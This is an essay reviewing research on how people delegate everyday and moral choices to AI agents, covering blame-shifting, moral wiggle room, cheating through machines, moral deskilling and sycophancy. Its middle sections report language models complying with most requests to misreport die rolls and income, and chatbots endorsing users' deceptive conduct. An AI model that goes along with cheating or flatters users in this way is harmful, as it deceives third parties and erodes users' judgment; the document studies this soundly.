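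| Area of life | Average | Two of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | Booking flights and hotels; making a packing list |
| Communication | 2.37 | Drafting messages; scheduling appointments |
| Learning | 2.26 | Practising a language; coding |
| Household | 2.09 | Finding recipes; planning repairs |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | Budgeting; managing subscriptions |
| Work | 1.96 | Applying for jobs; reviewing applicants |
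| Physical health | 1.95 | Looking into symptoms; managing medication |
| Creative work | 1.93 | Writing stories or articles; editing video |
| Mental health | 1.51 | Keeping a journal; finding ways to cope with stress |

People were more willing to delegate travel and communication than health. But the averages for all areas except mental health were within half a point of one another, so the clearest reluctance was about tasks involving people's own emotions. In 31.8% of answers about mental health tasks, people said the AI should do none of the task, about twice the rate across the whole survey. In 25.3% of answers about communication tasks, they said it should do everything, the highest share in any area.

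These figures may overstate what the public would accept. About 62% of the respondents had a positive view of AI, and more than half used a chatbot at least daily. They were also judging imaginary tasks, so they had not seen the AI get one wrong.

Respondents who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it. This held after the researchers allowed for other factors, such as trust, the area of life and expected savings, but the effect was small. On a scale of 0 to 4, respondents who were "extremely worried" wanted about 0.3 points less automation than those who were "not at all worried". By comparison, those who trusted the AI completely wanted about 1.9 points more than those who did not trust it at all.

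Two other questions came closer to measuring moral weight. They asked respondents how much each task affected their own long-term well-being or identity, and how much it influenced the well-being of people they cared about. Neither answer predicted how much automation respondents wanted once the model accounted for the other factors. This is discouraging if we hope that people will naturally keep the choices that matter most to others, but the analysis may hide some of the effect. If a woman trusts an AI less with a task because her family depends on it, the analysis will attribute her reluctance to low trust.

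### Do people want the final say?

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which an AI does much of the work and the human keeps authority over the decisions that matter. They base this partly on an open-ended question about how respondents would like the AI to perform the task. A researcher sorted 2,156 usable answers into categories, and an answer could belong to more than one.

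In about two-thirds of the answers (66.2%), people asked the AI to help, suggest or work alongside them. In nearly half (48.0%), they asked it to carry out the task itself, and in about a quarter (25.6%), they asked for both. People explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override what the AI did, or to make the final decision, in only 8.8% of the answers. One of them wanted the AI to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment."

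Fewer than one in ten answers explicitly asked for the feature that limits the AI's autonomy. Actual demand could easily be higher, because the question didn't mention approval and people may have assumed that they could always stop the AI. Someone who wants help thinking through a problem probably also expects to make the decision. The researchers also asked only people who wanted the AI to do at least some of the task, which left out those most determined to do it themselves.

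But a person who asks for help isn't necessarily asking for the final say. Someone can work closely with an AI on a budget and then do whatever it recommends. Only 15.0% of ratings in the survey favored handing over the whole task, which is good evidence that most people don't want to do so. The survey gives much weaker evidence that they want an approval checkpoint, where an agent stops and waits for the user's consent before acting. A company that added checkpoints only when users asked for them might add very few, even if many users would be upset to find them missing.

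Preferences also varied between tasks. In 91.9% of answers about support in emotional distress, people asked for help or collaboration. In 76.8% of answers about scheduling appointments, they asked the AI to do the job itself. These figures come from small groups, but they fit the idea that people are happy to delegate errands and want to stay involved when a task concerns their own feelings.

### Friends and family

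An earlier survey seems to show the opposite for communication. In *AI Delegates with a Dual Focus*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 70 people aged 20 to 60 whether they would let an AI delegate act and decide for them when they couldn't easily be present. The questions covered 12 everyday tasks and 20 kinds of relationship, and people answered on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (completely acceptable).

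Respondents had to assume that the delegate could "completely replicate" how they make decisions and behave, much like the agent that buys exactly the scarf Ruth would have bought. They still didn't like the idea when it involved the people closest to them. The median score was around 2 for a group of items that included partners, children, parents, close friends and keeping in touch with family, about 3.5 for a group with colleagues and ordinary friends, and about 4 for one with strangers, competitors and business negotiations.

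Zhang and colleagues formed these groups from the scores, so the groups were bound to differ. Which items were grouped together is more informative. Ruth's sister and her grieving friend would belong in the group that respondents most wanted to deal with themselves. Neighbours were in the group that respondents found most acceptable to hand over, in the same item as couriers and property managers, although Ruth may owe her neighbour an afternoon of carrying boxes. People seem to have judged by closeness, which is only a rough guide to what they owe someone.

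The researchers attribute the low scores to concerns about privacy and trust. Respondents who accepted that the delegate was a perfect copy of them had no reason to fear that it would choose badly, though they might still have worried about their private information. Any reluctance beyond privacy concerns would support the view that some acts have to come from the person. But respondents had never seen such a delegate, so it is hard to know whether they believed it could replicate them.

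The two surveys probably don't conflict, because their questions were about different things. The five communication tasks in the 2026 survey were translation, summarising conversations, scheduling appointments, dealing with customer service and drafting messages. Only drafting messages could easily involve a close friend, and its description didn't say who the messages were for. The 2024 questions were about a delegate that acts in the user's place rather than only writing drafts. Someone could consistently let an AI deal with customer service but not let it talk to her family.

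Attitudes may also have changed in two years, as more people got used to AI. To test whether the recipient matters, researchers would have to keep the task the same and vary the recipient, for example by asking about a message to a landlord and one to a bereaved friend. Wheeler and colleagues had fewer than 60 answers per task on average and didn't compare how much automation people wanted for individual tasks. The shopping and money tasks in the two surveys didn't include choosing a present or giving to charity, so they are weak evidence about those parts of Ruth's week.

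The Claude conversations are harder to reconcile with the 2024 survey, since personal relationships were the most common subject of the scripts. One possible explanation is that only a small minority of people ask for scripts, which is consistent with a low median. Another is that survey answers don't predict what people will do under pressure. A man might sincerely say that no AI should speak to his wife for him, and then, after a quarrel, ask Claude what to text her.

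## Do people feel less responsible when an AI acts for them?

A man who asks Claude what to text his wife may want better wording, but he may also want the message to be a little less his own in case it makes things worse. Responsibility shifting means delegating a choice to feel, or appear, less answerable for it. People who use agents this way will be most tempted to hand over the choices that trouble them, which are often the morally serious ones.

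Most experiments measure whether people get less blame or behave worse, which is different from whether they feel less responsible. Few ask people how responsible they feel, and the answers are hard to interpret.

### Shifting blame onto other people

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each group 20 points to divide, each point worth about $2.40. Player A could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one of 9 points each for himself and player B and 1 point each for the other two. He could also leave the choice to B, who gained just as much from the unfair split. One of the two players who stood to lose could then spend a point to take up to 7 points away from the others.

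When A chose the unfair split himself, these players took an average of 4.27 points from him. When he left the choice to B and B chose the unfair split, they took 1.31 points from A and 3.96 from B. B got most of the blame even though A could have guaranteed a fair split.

Many players in A's position seem to have expected this. Only 17% delegated when the losers could not punish, compared with 56% when they could. When other students played ten rounds, delegation became more common, but the losers did not start punishing A more for it.

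A software agent has no points to lose, so the closest comparison is a version in which A could delegate only to a computerised die. Everyone knew the die would produce the unfair split 40% of the time. When it did, the losers took 2.98 points from A, compared with 4.64 when he chose the unfair split himself. Delegating to the die reduced A's punishment less than delegating to B had.

Oexl and Grossman (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, found that people can shift blame onto a human go-between even when that person can choose only between two unfair outcomes. They couldn't shift it in the same way onto a go-between who merely triggered a random draw. People's ability to shift blame onto an AI agent may therefore depend on whether they see it as making a choice or as producing a random result.

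### Moral wiggle room

People also want to think well of themselves, even when nobody can punish them. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, studied this with a dictator game, in which one player decides alone how to share money with another. In some versions, players could leave the effect of their choice on the other person uncertain at no cost, and they were then significantly less generous. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment designed to rule out other explanations.

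Someone who wanted the other player to get a fair share would have wanted to know how her choice affected that player. Many players apparently wanted to avoid seeing themselves as unfair, and they could do that just as well by not knowing. Uncertainty that lets people act selfishly and still think well of themselves is called moral wiggle room.

An AI agent could give people plenty of room to avoid feeling responsible. Suppose Ruth has promised to help her neighbour move and no longer feels like it. She might hesitate to write him a lie about being ill. It would be easier to tell her agent "get me out of Saturday without upsetting him" and not look at what it sends.

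### Delegating a donation to an AI or a person

In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) tested whether people would rather delegate a moral decision to an AI than to another person. The 5,639 participants in their two experiments could choose between a $5 donation to the Against Malaria Foundation for one child's mosquito net and a $7 donation to Helen Keller International for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers carried out the decisions of about one in ten participants and paid for the donations.

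Before choosing, participants could hand the decision over to a delegate. If they did, they would never learn which charity got the money. The researchers randomly chose whether to offer each person another participant or an AI as the delegate. Nobody stood to gain from either donation, so the task did not test selfishness. Like Ruth dividing her $1,000, participants faced a choice in which helping some people meant not helping others.

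In the first experiment, with 800 people who were mostly students, 17% delegated the decision when they could use an AI and 6.75% when they could use a person. In the second, which drew on the general population in Germany and the US, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. Earlier research mostly found that people dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions, but they may mind it less when they face a hard decision themselves. Even so, a large majority in both experiments made the decision themselves.

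Hüholt and Szech also tried making the choice more unpleasant by having some participants in the first experiment decide which of two donation vouchers to destroy. This made no significant difference to how many delegated. In the second experiment, however, 41.0% of those who found the choice very difficult delegated, compared with 16.8% of those who found it very easy. This is some evidence against the idea that people delegated because they didn't care.

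People gave different reasons for delegating to a person than for delegating to an AI. In the first experiment, 12 of the 27 people who delegated to another participant said they wanted to hand over responsibility, and only one said the other person would decide better. Of the 68 who delegated to the AI, 13 mentioned responsibility and 30 said the AI would make a better decision.

People who expected the AI to be wiser than another participant had no evidence for this, because the researchers had told them nothing about how it worked. It was a neural network trained to imitate the participants who had decided for themselves.

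Hüholt and Szech suspect that the AI gave people moral wiggle room. When nobody has described an AI's abilities, you can tell yourself that it knows best, whereas it is hard to justify leaving a moral choice to a random stranger without admitting that you would rather not face it. But some people may have sincerely believed that the AI knew best, because they had found ChatGPT useful for other things.

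### Real and hypothetical stakes

To separate the two explanations, Hüholt and Szech made the decision real for some participants in the second experiment and hypothetical for others. A hypothetical decision carries less responsibility, so people have less reason to avoid that responsibility by delegating. Participants delegated to the AI more often when the decision was real (29.7%, compared with 25.9% when it was hypothetical), but they delegated to another person less often (15.9%, compared with 20.7%).

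The researchers hadn't predicted that drop. They suggest that people feel a duty to decide when the alternative is another human, but not when it is an AI. Saving effort can't explain the difference, because delegating to either a human or an AI spared people the choice.

Hüholt and Szech report an odds ratio of 0.60 for this result and misinterpret it as meaning that delegation to AI was 40% less likely in hypothetical decisions. The odds of delegating are the share of people who delegate divided by the share who don't. For AI, the odds were about 0.35 in hypothetical decisions and 0.42 in real ones, a ratio of 0.83. For human delegates, the same ratio was about 1.38. The reported 0.60 is 0.83 divided by 1.38, so it compares the difference between hypothetical and real decisions for AI with the same difference for human delegates.

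Delegation to the AI was 3.8 percentage points lower in hypothetical decisions than in those with real stakes, a relative drop of about 13%. More of the divergence came from people who could delegate only to another participant, so the result is better evidence that real stakes make people reluctant to rely on a stranger than that they make people more willing to rely on an AI.

The researchers also asked everyone to rate, from 1 to 5, how well an AI can make moral decisions. Among people who could delegate to the AI, the average was 2.81 when the decision was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among people who could delegate only to a person, it was 2.47 in both cases. This fits the idea that people talk themselves into trusting the AI when that belief is useful to them.

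But the effect is tiny (d = 0.17, meaning the averages differ by 0.17 standard deviations). If we picked one person at random from each AI group, the person with the real decision would have the higher opinion of AI only about 55% of the time. Both averages were also below the midpoint of the scale, so people on the whole still doubted that an AI could do this well. A more innocent explanation is also possible, since participants may have assumed that a university wouldn't let an AI direct real donations unless it worked.

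### Did they feel less responsible?

Hüholt and Szech asked participants how responsible they felt, how responsible they wanted to be, and whether they had a moral obligation to make such a decision. People who delegated gave ratings about 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale than people who decided for themselves. The gap was 0.24 points wider when the delegate was an AI.

People decided for themselves whether to hand the choice to an AI, so those who already felt little responsibility may have been more willing to do so. Hüholt and Szech acknowledge that they can't tell whether delegating made people feel less responsible or the feeling came first.

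The researchers chose at random whether to offer people an AI or a person, so comparing everyone in the two groups avoids this problem. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that average responsibility was about the same in both. People who kept the decision felt slightly more responsible when the alternative was an AI (by 0.16 points), which roughly offset the lower ratings from those who delegated. More people delegated when offered an AI, so if delegating to one greatly reduced their sense of responsibility, that group's average should have been lower. Turning down an AI may make people feel more responsible and so hide the effect, but it is at least as likely that the AI mainly attracted people who already felt less responsible.

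### Cheating through a machine

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave people a financial reason to lie about die rolls. Participants saw ten rolls and earned one to six cents for each, depending on the number they reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total, while reporting ten sixes earned 60. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program, in one of three ways, to do it for them.

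| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| **The participant** | Typed in each result | 95% |
| **A program following rules** | Wrote what to report for each number on the die | About 75% |
| **A program trained on examples** | Picked honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest data | About 50% |
| **A program with a goal** | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

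In a second experiment with 801 people, those in the three program groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty was almost the same as in the table. The first experiment is better evidence because people there had no choice about delegating, so dishonest people can't have been more likely to end up with the program.

The 15% needs careful interpretation because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. A person who turned it one notch towards profit counted as a cheat. But the researchers found the same pattern when they looked at the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

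Vague instructions made cheating easier, as you would expect from moral wiggle room. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, the researchers compare the dial to asking someone to minimise your tax burden and then looking the other way. More surprisingly, honesty fell even when people had to write the rules. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" can't pretend not to know what will happen, but may find it easier to write the lie down once than to tell it ten times.

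Köbis and colleagues also asked participants how guilty and how responsible they felt, but found no clear pattern in the answers. Delegation changed what people did, but if it did so by making them feel less responsible, the questionnaires didn't show it.

### Is it ignorance or wording?

Participants using the dial didn't know exactly what the program would report, and the word "profit" let them avoid thinking of it as cheating. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025) tested these two factors separately with 788 people in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*. Some participants could preview what the program would report at each setting and how much they would earn. The researchers also relabeled the ends of the scale "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" for some participants.

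The preview had no significant effect on cheating, although people used it and predicted their earnings better as a result. Replacing the neutral labels with moral ones lowered the average setting from 4.80 to 3.56 on a scale from 1 (honest) to 7 (maximum cheating), and the most common choice changed from 7 to 1. Even so, 20% of people chose the maximum when the label called it cheating.

So people in this task could know exactly what the program would do and still ask for it, as long as the description was respectable. Their wiggle room had little to do with ignorance of the consequences. This matters for agents because users mostly give them instructions in respectable terms. Ruth wouldn't ask an agent to lie to her neighbour, but asking it to "find a polite way out" may have the same result. She might still send the message after seeing a preview that described its false excuse as a way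 to protect his feelings.

Reported guilt was low in every group, regardless of the labels or whether people had seen the preview. As in the earlier study, it didn't vary with how people behaved.

### What people ask for, and what they get

People instruct Muse and Dots in words, not with a dial. In a further experiment by Köbis and colleagues, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, once for a human helper and once for a chatbot. Participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some dishonesty, much the same as when people had to write rules. Their requests to the human and the chatbot did not differ reliably.

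The researchers then repeated the experiment with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their earnings, and 35% of whatever they declared went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted the machine to declare 82.9% of their income and the human to declare 85.0%, a statistically significant but small difference. In these experiments, people were willing to cheat through a delegate, and it made little difference whether the delegate was a human or a machine.

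The helpers' behaviour differed much more. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, human helpers complied with 42% of fully dishonest requests in the die game, and OpenAI's GPT-4 complied with 93%. In the tax game, the figures were 26% for human helpers and 61% for GPT-4. The human helpers gave up a bonus when they refused.

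In the tax results, when someone asked for all of the income to be hidden, human helpers and GPT-4 each declared all of it 35% of the time, so the results don't quite show that people have a conscience and machines don't. But the human helpers compromised more often, declaring part of the income in 39% of cases, compared with 4% for GPT-4. A person who delegates to another human may therefore end up behaving somewhat better than she asked to, whereas these models more often did exactly what she asked.

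Köbis and colleagues also passed the dishonest requests from the die game to three other models. Without an added warning, Meta's Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of them, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98%. The researchers then tried three warnings: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a flat ban on misreporting. They placed each warning in the developer's background instructions or at the end of the user's message.

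GPT-4 became mostly honest with any of the warnings. The other three models mostly kept cheating unless the outright ban came at the end of the user's message. In the tax game, warnings placed there worked well on every model except Llama. A user who wants to cheat won't add such a ban, so a developer would have to insert it and know in advance which kind of cheating to forbid.

All four models came out in 2023 or 2024, well before Muse and Dots, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a current agent would go along with a dishonest request. Newer models might refuse more, but we can't assume so from this experiment, because the oldest model was the easiest to talk out of cheating. The results about vague goals should stay relevant longer, because they concern what people ask for, and people made those requests to very simple programs.

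### Bringing ChatGPT into a selfish decision

Köbis and colleagues studied cheating, but most of the choices in Ruth's week involve no dishonesty. *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025) examines ordinary selfishness. Each participant received $10 to divide with a recipient. Participants could involve ChatGPT in the decision, and it would then carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. Around 35% chose to involve it, even though this made the experiment take much longer, and they gave significantly less than the other participants. Those who thought the AI bore more responsibility for the transfer were also more likely to involve it.

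People chose whether to involve ChatGPT, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Someone who had already decided to keep most of the money might have liked having an intermediary deliver the bad news, in which case the AI didn't make her less generous.

Tontrup and Sprigman reply that people who generally care more about others were more likely to involve ChatGPT. Such people would normally give more, so this kind of self-selection should, if anything, have made the ChatGPT group look generous. The point is good but not conclusive, because some generous people might have felt less generous that day, or especially guilty about wanting the money, and they would have had the most use for an intermediary.

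The researchers also ran a version in which an ordinary computer program replaced ChatGPT and followed the same procedure, to separate the effect of an apparently responsible AI from the effect of using any intermediary. The fairest test would compare everyone offered ChatGPT with everyone offered the program, including those who declined, because people's choices then wouldn't affect which group they were in. A lower average among only those who accepted is weaker evidence.

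### When delegation makes people cooperate

In at least one experiment, delegation seems to have made people behave better. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021) used a game that resembles climate change. Six players each start with 40 units of money and can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left, so each player would like the others to pay. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance that they all lose everything.

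When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. In another version, players had to choose one of five simple agents to play all ten rounds for them, such as one that always paid 2 or one that paid only when the others had fallen behind. Of these groups, 13 of 15 reached the target. When players set an agent's rules themselves, 7 of 8 groups did.

The sample is small enough that one more failure among the eight groups would have lowered the success rate from 87.5% to 75%. The groups without agents also came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers didn't randomly assign people to play or delegate. The result gives reason to doubt that delegation always makes people more selfish, but it is weak evidence that delegation generally makes them cooperate.

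Delegation might have helped here partly because players had to settle on a plan before the game started and couldn't abandon it out of anger when someone else paid nothing. Most said they had wanted the group to succeed. Players also had a selfish reason to cooperate, since everyone was likely to lose their money if the group failed, whereas in the die game cheating always paid.

Players also delegated differently. They chose an agent by what it would do, or wrote its rules, so they were less able to use a vague goal as an excuse. The forgetful donor who sets up a regular payment delegates in much the same way, and she takes on responsibility by committing herself in advance.

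People in this experiment were still ready to blame machines. In a further version, three people played alongside three agents without knowing which players were which. These groups didn't show the same improvement. Of the 15 people whose group failed, 80% thought the humans had contributed more, when the agents had contributed very slightly more. That is a small sample, but it suggests that people can blame an agent for a failure it did nothing to cause. Most people in the versions with delegation also said they would rather play for themselves next time.

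### How other people judge the user

Whether delegating to an AI spares the user any blame depends partly on the standards other people apply. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 1,153 people in the UK to rate different ways of splitting £10 between two people. One group rated splits chosen by a person, while the other rated splits that the person had left to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Participants earned a bonus for giving the most common answer, so their ratings reflect what they thought others would consider appropriate.

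Both groups thought an equal split was best. But participants rated 8 of the 11 possible splits as less appropriate when they came from the model. The difference was clearest for splits that favoured the person who had delegated, reaching 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1 when the recipient got £4.

The equal split also scored about 0.20 points lower when the model chose it. An equal split is fair, so participants may have objected partly to someone leaving the decision to a machine. This fits the argument that other people can want the user to do the thinking, though here the recipient was a stranger and only money was at stake.

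The objection doesn't apply to everything a model might do. In a second experiment, with 1,505 people in the US, the recipient could reject an offer, leaving both sides with nothing. Participants thought it no less appropriate for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf than for the person to. They seem to accept an agent that turns down a bad deal for its user more readily than one that decides what the user gives to others.

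These ratings measure whether people think a split is appropriate, and people could disapprove of a model's decision without holding its user fully responsible. Some evidence suggests that they do. Hüholt and Szech cite an experiment by Feier and colleagues in which people punished decision-makers less for a bad outcome when those decision-makers had delegated the task to a machine instead of a person. They also cite Dong and Bocian, who found that people assign more responsibility to an AI when judging their own wrongdoing with it than when judging someone else's. If Ruth's agent tells the neighbour that she is ill, she may come to think of the lie as the agent's, even though the neighbour may well think of it as hers.

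## Does moral skill fade when an AI does the deciding?

The experiments on blame and cheating looked at single choices. Someone who uses an agent every day for years may also gradually get worse at the kinds of choices it makes for her. Suppose Ruth lets her agent answer every friend in trouble and every neighbour who wants a favour. In five years she may be slower to notice that a friend is struggling, or may not know what to say when a friend turns up in tears.

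Evidence could show whether moral skill fades when an AI does the deciding, but most of the evidence so far concerns other skills, such as spotting growths in the bowel and solving maths problems.

### Vallor's argument

The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, made the best-known case for moral deskilling. She was writing about soldiers, who might lose the ability to use force ethically if drones and targeting software took over their decisions. Applied to anyone who delegates, her argument goes roughly like this:

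1. Nobody can be virtuous without moral skill. (Conceptual)
2. People gain and keep moral skill through repeated practice, with feedback from those who already have it. (Empirical)
3. When machines make moral decisions, people get less of this practice. (Empirical)
4. They don't make up for it elsewhere. (Empirical, and mostly implicit in Vallor)
5. Therefore, they lose moral skill, and some of their virtue with it.

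Vallor holds that virtue takes more than skill. Following Aristotle, she says that someone can know how to do the right thing and still lack virtue, because they do it unreliably or for the wrong reasons. But good intentions aren't enough without skill. An honest person wants to tell the truth and also knows whom to tell, when, and how much. Someone who tells a widow at the funeral that the doctors could have saved her husband may be truthful but lacks this skill.

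Moral skill may take practice, but private life offers much less feedback than the army. A soldier has instructors and commanders who can correct him. A grieving friend who gets a clumsy letter will probably just say thank you, so Ruth could write 20 of them without improving. If so, she loses less by delegating them than Vallor's argument implies. She might also learn more from a machine that told her honestly how her letter sounded. Vallor suggests that AI could give soldiers better feedback on whether their decisions meet standards of honour and restraint.

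How much practice people lose depends on the technology and how they use it. Vallor accepts this, and notes that computers freed many office workers from filing and copying so they could do more demanding work. She also mentions people in the 1920s who feared that the telephone would ruin our capacity for moral interaction.

It is harder to say whether people make up for the lost practice elsewhere. If an agent handles all her messages, Ruth still deals with colleagues, relatives and strangers in person. But moral skills may be narrow. Being patient with a toddler doesn't obviously prepare someone to refuse an unfair request from her boss, so Ruth could get worse at comforting people in writing while keeping her other moral skills.

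Deskilling could also affect users who keep the final say. Vallor argues that a supervisor is fit to overrule a decision only if she has experience making similar ones. If Ruth hasn't written a condolence letter for years, she may struggle to tell whether her agent's draft is any good, which would make her less likely than she once was to stop a bad letter from reaching her friend.

### Doctors who used AI to find growths

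The closest thing to direct evidence that AI makes people lose a skill comes from colonoscopies. A doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors, averaging more than 27 years in practice, at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The system switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the researchers could see how the doctors did without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after.

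The researchers allowed for the patients' age and sex, but they couldn't randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period. The total number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, which let the centres take more people off their waiting lists. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

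The examinations with AI make this harder to dismiss. Doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of them, which is also below the rate before doctors began using AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Perhaps the AI made up for only part of the skill the doctors had lost, or perhaps there was less to find. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed in the examinations without AI.

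*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only this one study with direct evidence on how doctors perform without AI after getting used to it. A later Norwegian trial suggests the opposite of what that study found. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

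| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Less experienced (7)** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Experienced (6)** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before. The trial can't rule out a modest loss, since the results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of up to about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp. The less experienced doctors also had well over a year more experience with colonoscopies by the last phase, so they might have been expected to improve anyway, which could hide some harm.

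Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors may come to rely on the marks on the screen and look less carefully without them, then recover once they know the marks aren't coming back. If so, they kept the skill but stopped using it fully.

That would be good news for someone who gives up her agent, but most users won't do that. Muse and Dots are designed to keep working in the background, so their users are more like the Polish doctors, who worked with AI one day and without it the next. Ruth might pay less attention when she meets her friend for coffee because she is used to her agent telling her when something is wrong.

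### Students and programmers

Randomised experiments give stronger evidence about cause and effect, but the best ones cover short periods and skills that people are still learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in Turkey over four maths sessions. Some classes practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, others with a version that gave hints designed with teachers, and the rest without AI. The students then took an exam on the same material without AI.

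Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the classes without AI on the practice problems, but 17% worse in the exam. The version that gave hints improved practice scores by 127%, and its users did about as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI. Students often used the ordinary chatbot to get answers, while those given hints still had to do much of the reasoning.

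Shen and Tamkin found something similar among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They gave 52 software developers tasks using a programming library that was new to them, and randomly chose who could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. Developers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who had it write the code. But the developers chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may have been the ones who asked more questions.

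Both experiments show that AI can stop people from gaining a skill, which *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025) calls "upskilling inhibition" and treats as a separate risk for trainee doctors. Neither shows that people lost a skill they already had. The difference matters for moral skill too. Ruth learned to apologise long before she had an agent, but a teenager whose agent has written every difficult message she has ever sent may never learn how.

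Adults who lose a skill can often regain it fairly quickly. In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue that AI could gradually erode people's ability to act for themselves, but they accept the long-standing finding that people relearn things faster than they first learned them. They worry that someone may need the skill before she has had time to relearn it. Ruth can spend an evening on a letter, but she has to answer a friend at her door right away.

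### How much do these skills resemble moral judgment?

Finding a polyp is like the noticing part of moral agency, because both require attention to something easy to miss that nobody has pointed out. A doctor who expects a box to appear around any polyp may look less carefully, and a user who expects her agent to flag bad news may skim her friends' messages.

The similarity is weaker for judging. A laboratory can check whether a growth is an adenoma, and Bastani and colleagues could mark every student's maths against the right answers. But no test can settle whether the friend wanted a visit or some peace, and reasonable people might disagree about who wrote the better apology.

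Moral skill also depends on caring about people. Ruth's fondness for her friend may be the main reason she notices that her friend has gone quiet, and that fondness won't necessarily fade because software does some of the typing. But looking after people may help keep her fond of them. None of these experiments measured anything like that.

Margondai and colleagues also cite navigation research in which people who had relied more on GPS had poorer spatial memory when they had to find their own way. They describe the overall evidence as "convergent rather than conclusive", partly because many of the studies are correlational. The evidence is weaker still for moral skill, because findings about doctors, students and drivers may not apply to someone deciding how to treat a friend.

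### The search for direct evidence

*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers 937 papers on how technologies from television to chatbots might harm people's thinking. Of these, 584 reported empirical research, but only 21 of those focused on modern AI, and they relied heavily on self-reports.

The short section on moral deskilling describes a literature of mostly conceptual and narrative reviews, with a few systematic ones. The only empirical study it describes took place in a classroom and found a modest link between AI use and students' development, but the researchers did not fully randomise who used AI. Much of the rest draws on arguments like Vallor's. A long list of papers warning about moral deskilling can therefore look like stronger evidence than it is.

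The review by Žnidarič and colleagues may have missed recent experiments, because the search for its starting papers ran from July 2024 to August 2025. It also covered only harms, so it would have left out a trial in which AI improved people's moral skill. Still, no published study appears to have measured people's unaided moral skill before and after a long period of delegating moral choices to AI.

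The closest experimental evidence is about flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng and colleagues found that, across 11 models, AI endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone.

The researchers then ran preregistered experiments on how this affects people. In one, participants talked to a chatbot about a conflict in their own lives. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot were left more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

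This shows that AI can affect a moral decision that someone still makes herself, but not that she has lost any skill. A person whose best friend always takes her side may also be slow to apologise, but she might judge the quarrel well after talking to someone more honest. The evidence of dependence is also limited, because someone who wants to use a chatbot again may still be able to manage without it.

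But the results bear on Vallor's claim that people need practice with corrective feedback. Someone can write every message herself and still learn the wrong lessons if her adviser keeps telling her that the other person is to blame. If people prefer such an adviser, they may get more of their feedback from it. So AI could weaken moral skill even in people who delegate nothing to it.

### Could AI make people better at moral decisions?

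The philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu think AI could improve people's moral decisions. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), they propose a system that would learn a user's principles, gather the relevant facts, and advise her on what those principles imply. It would be impartial and consistent, but would start from her values rather than a single moral theory. They argue that this would strengthen her autonomy, because bias and ignorance often stop people from acting on what they believe.

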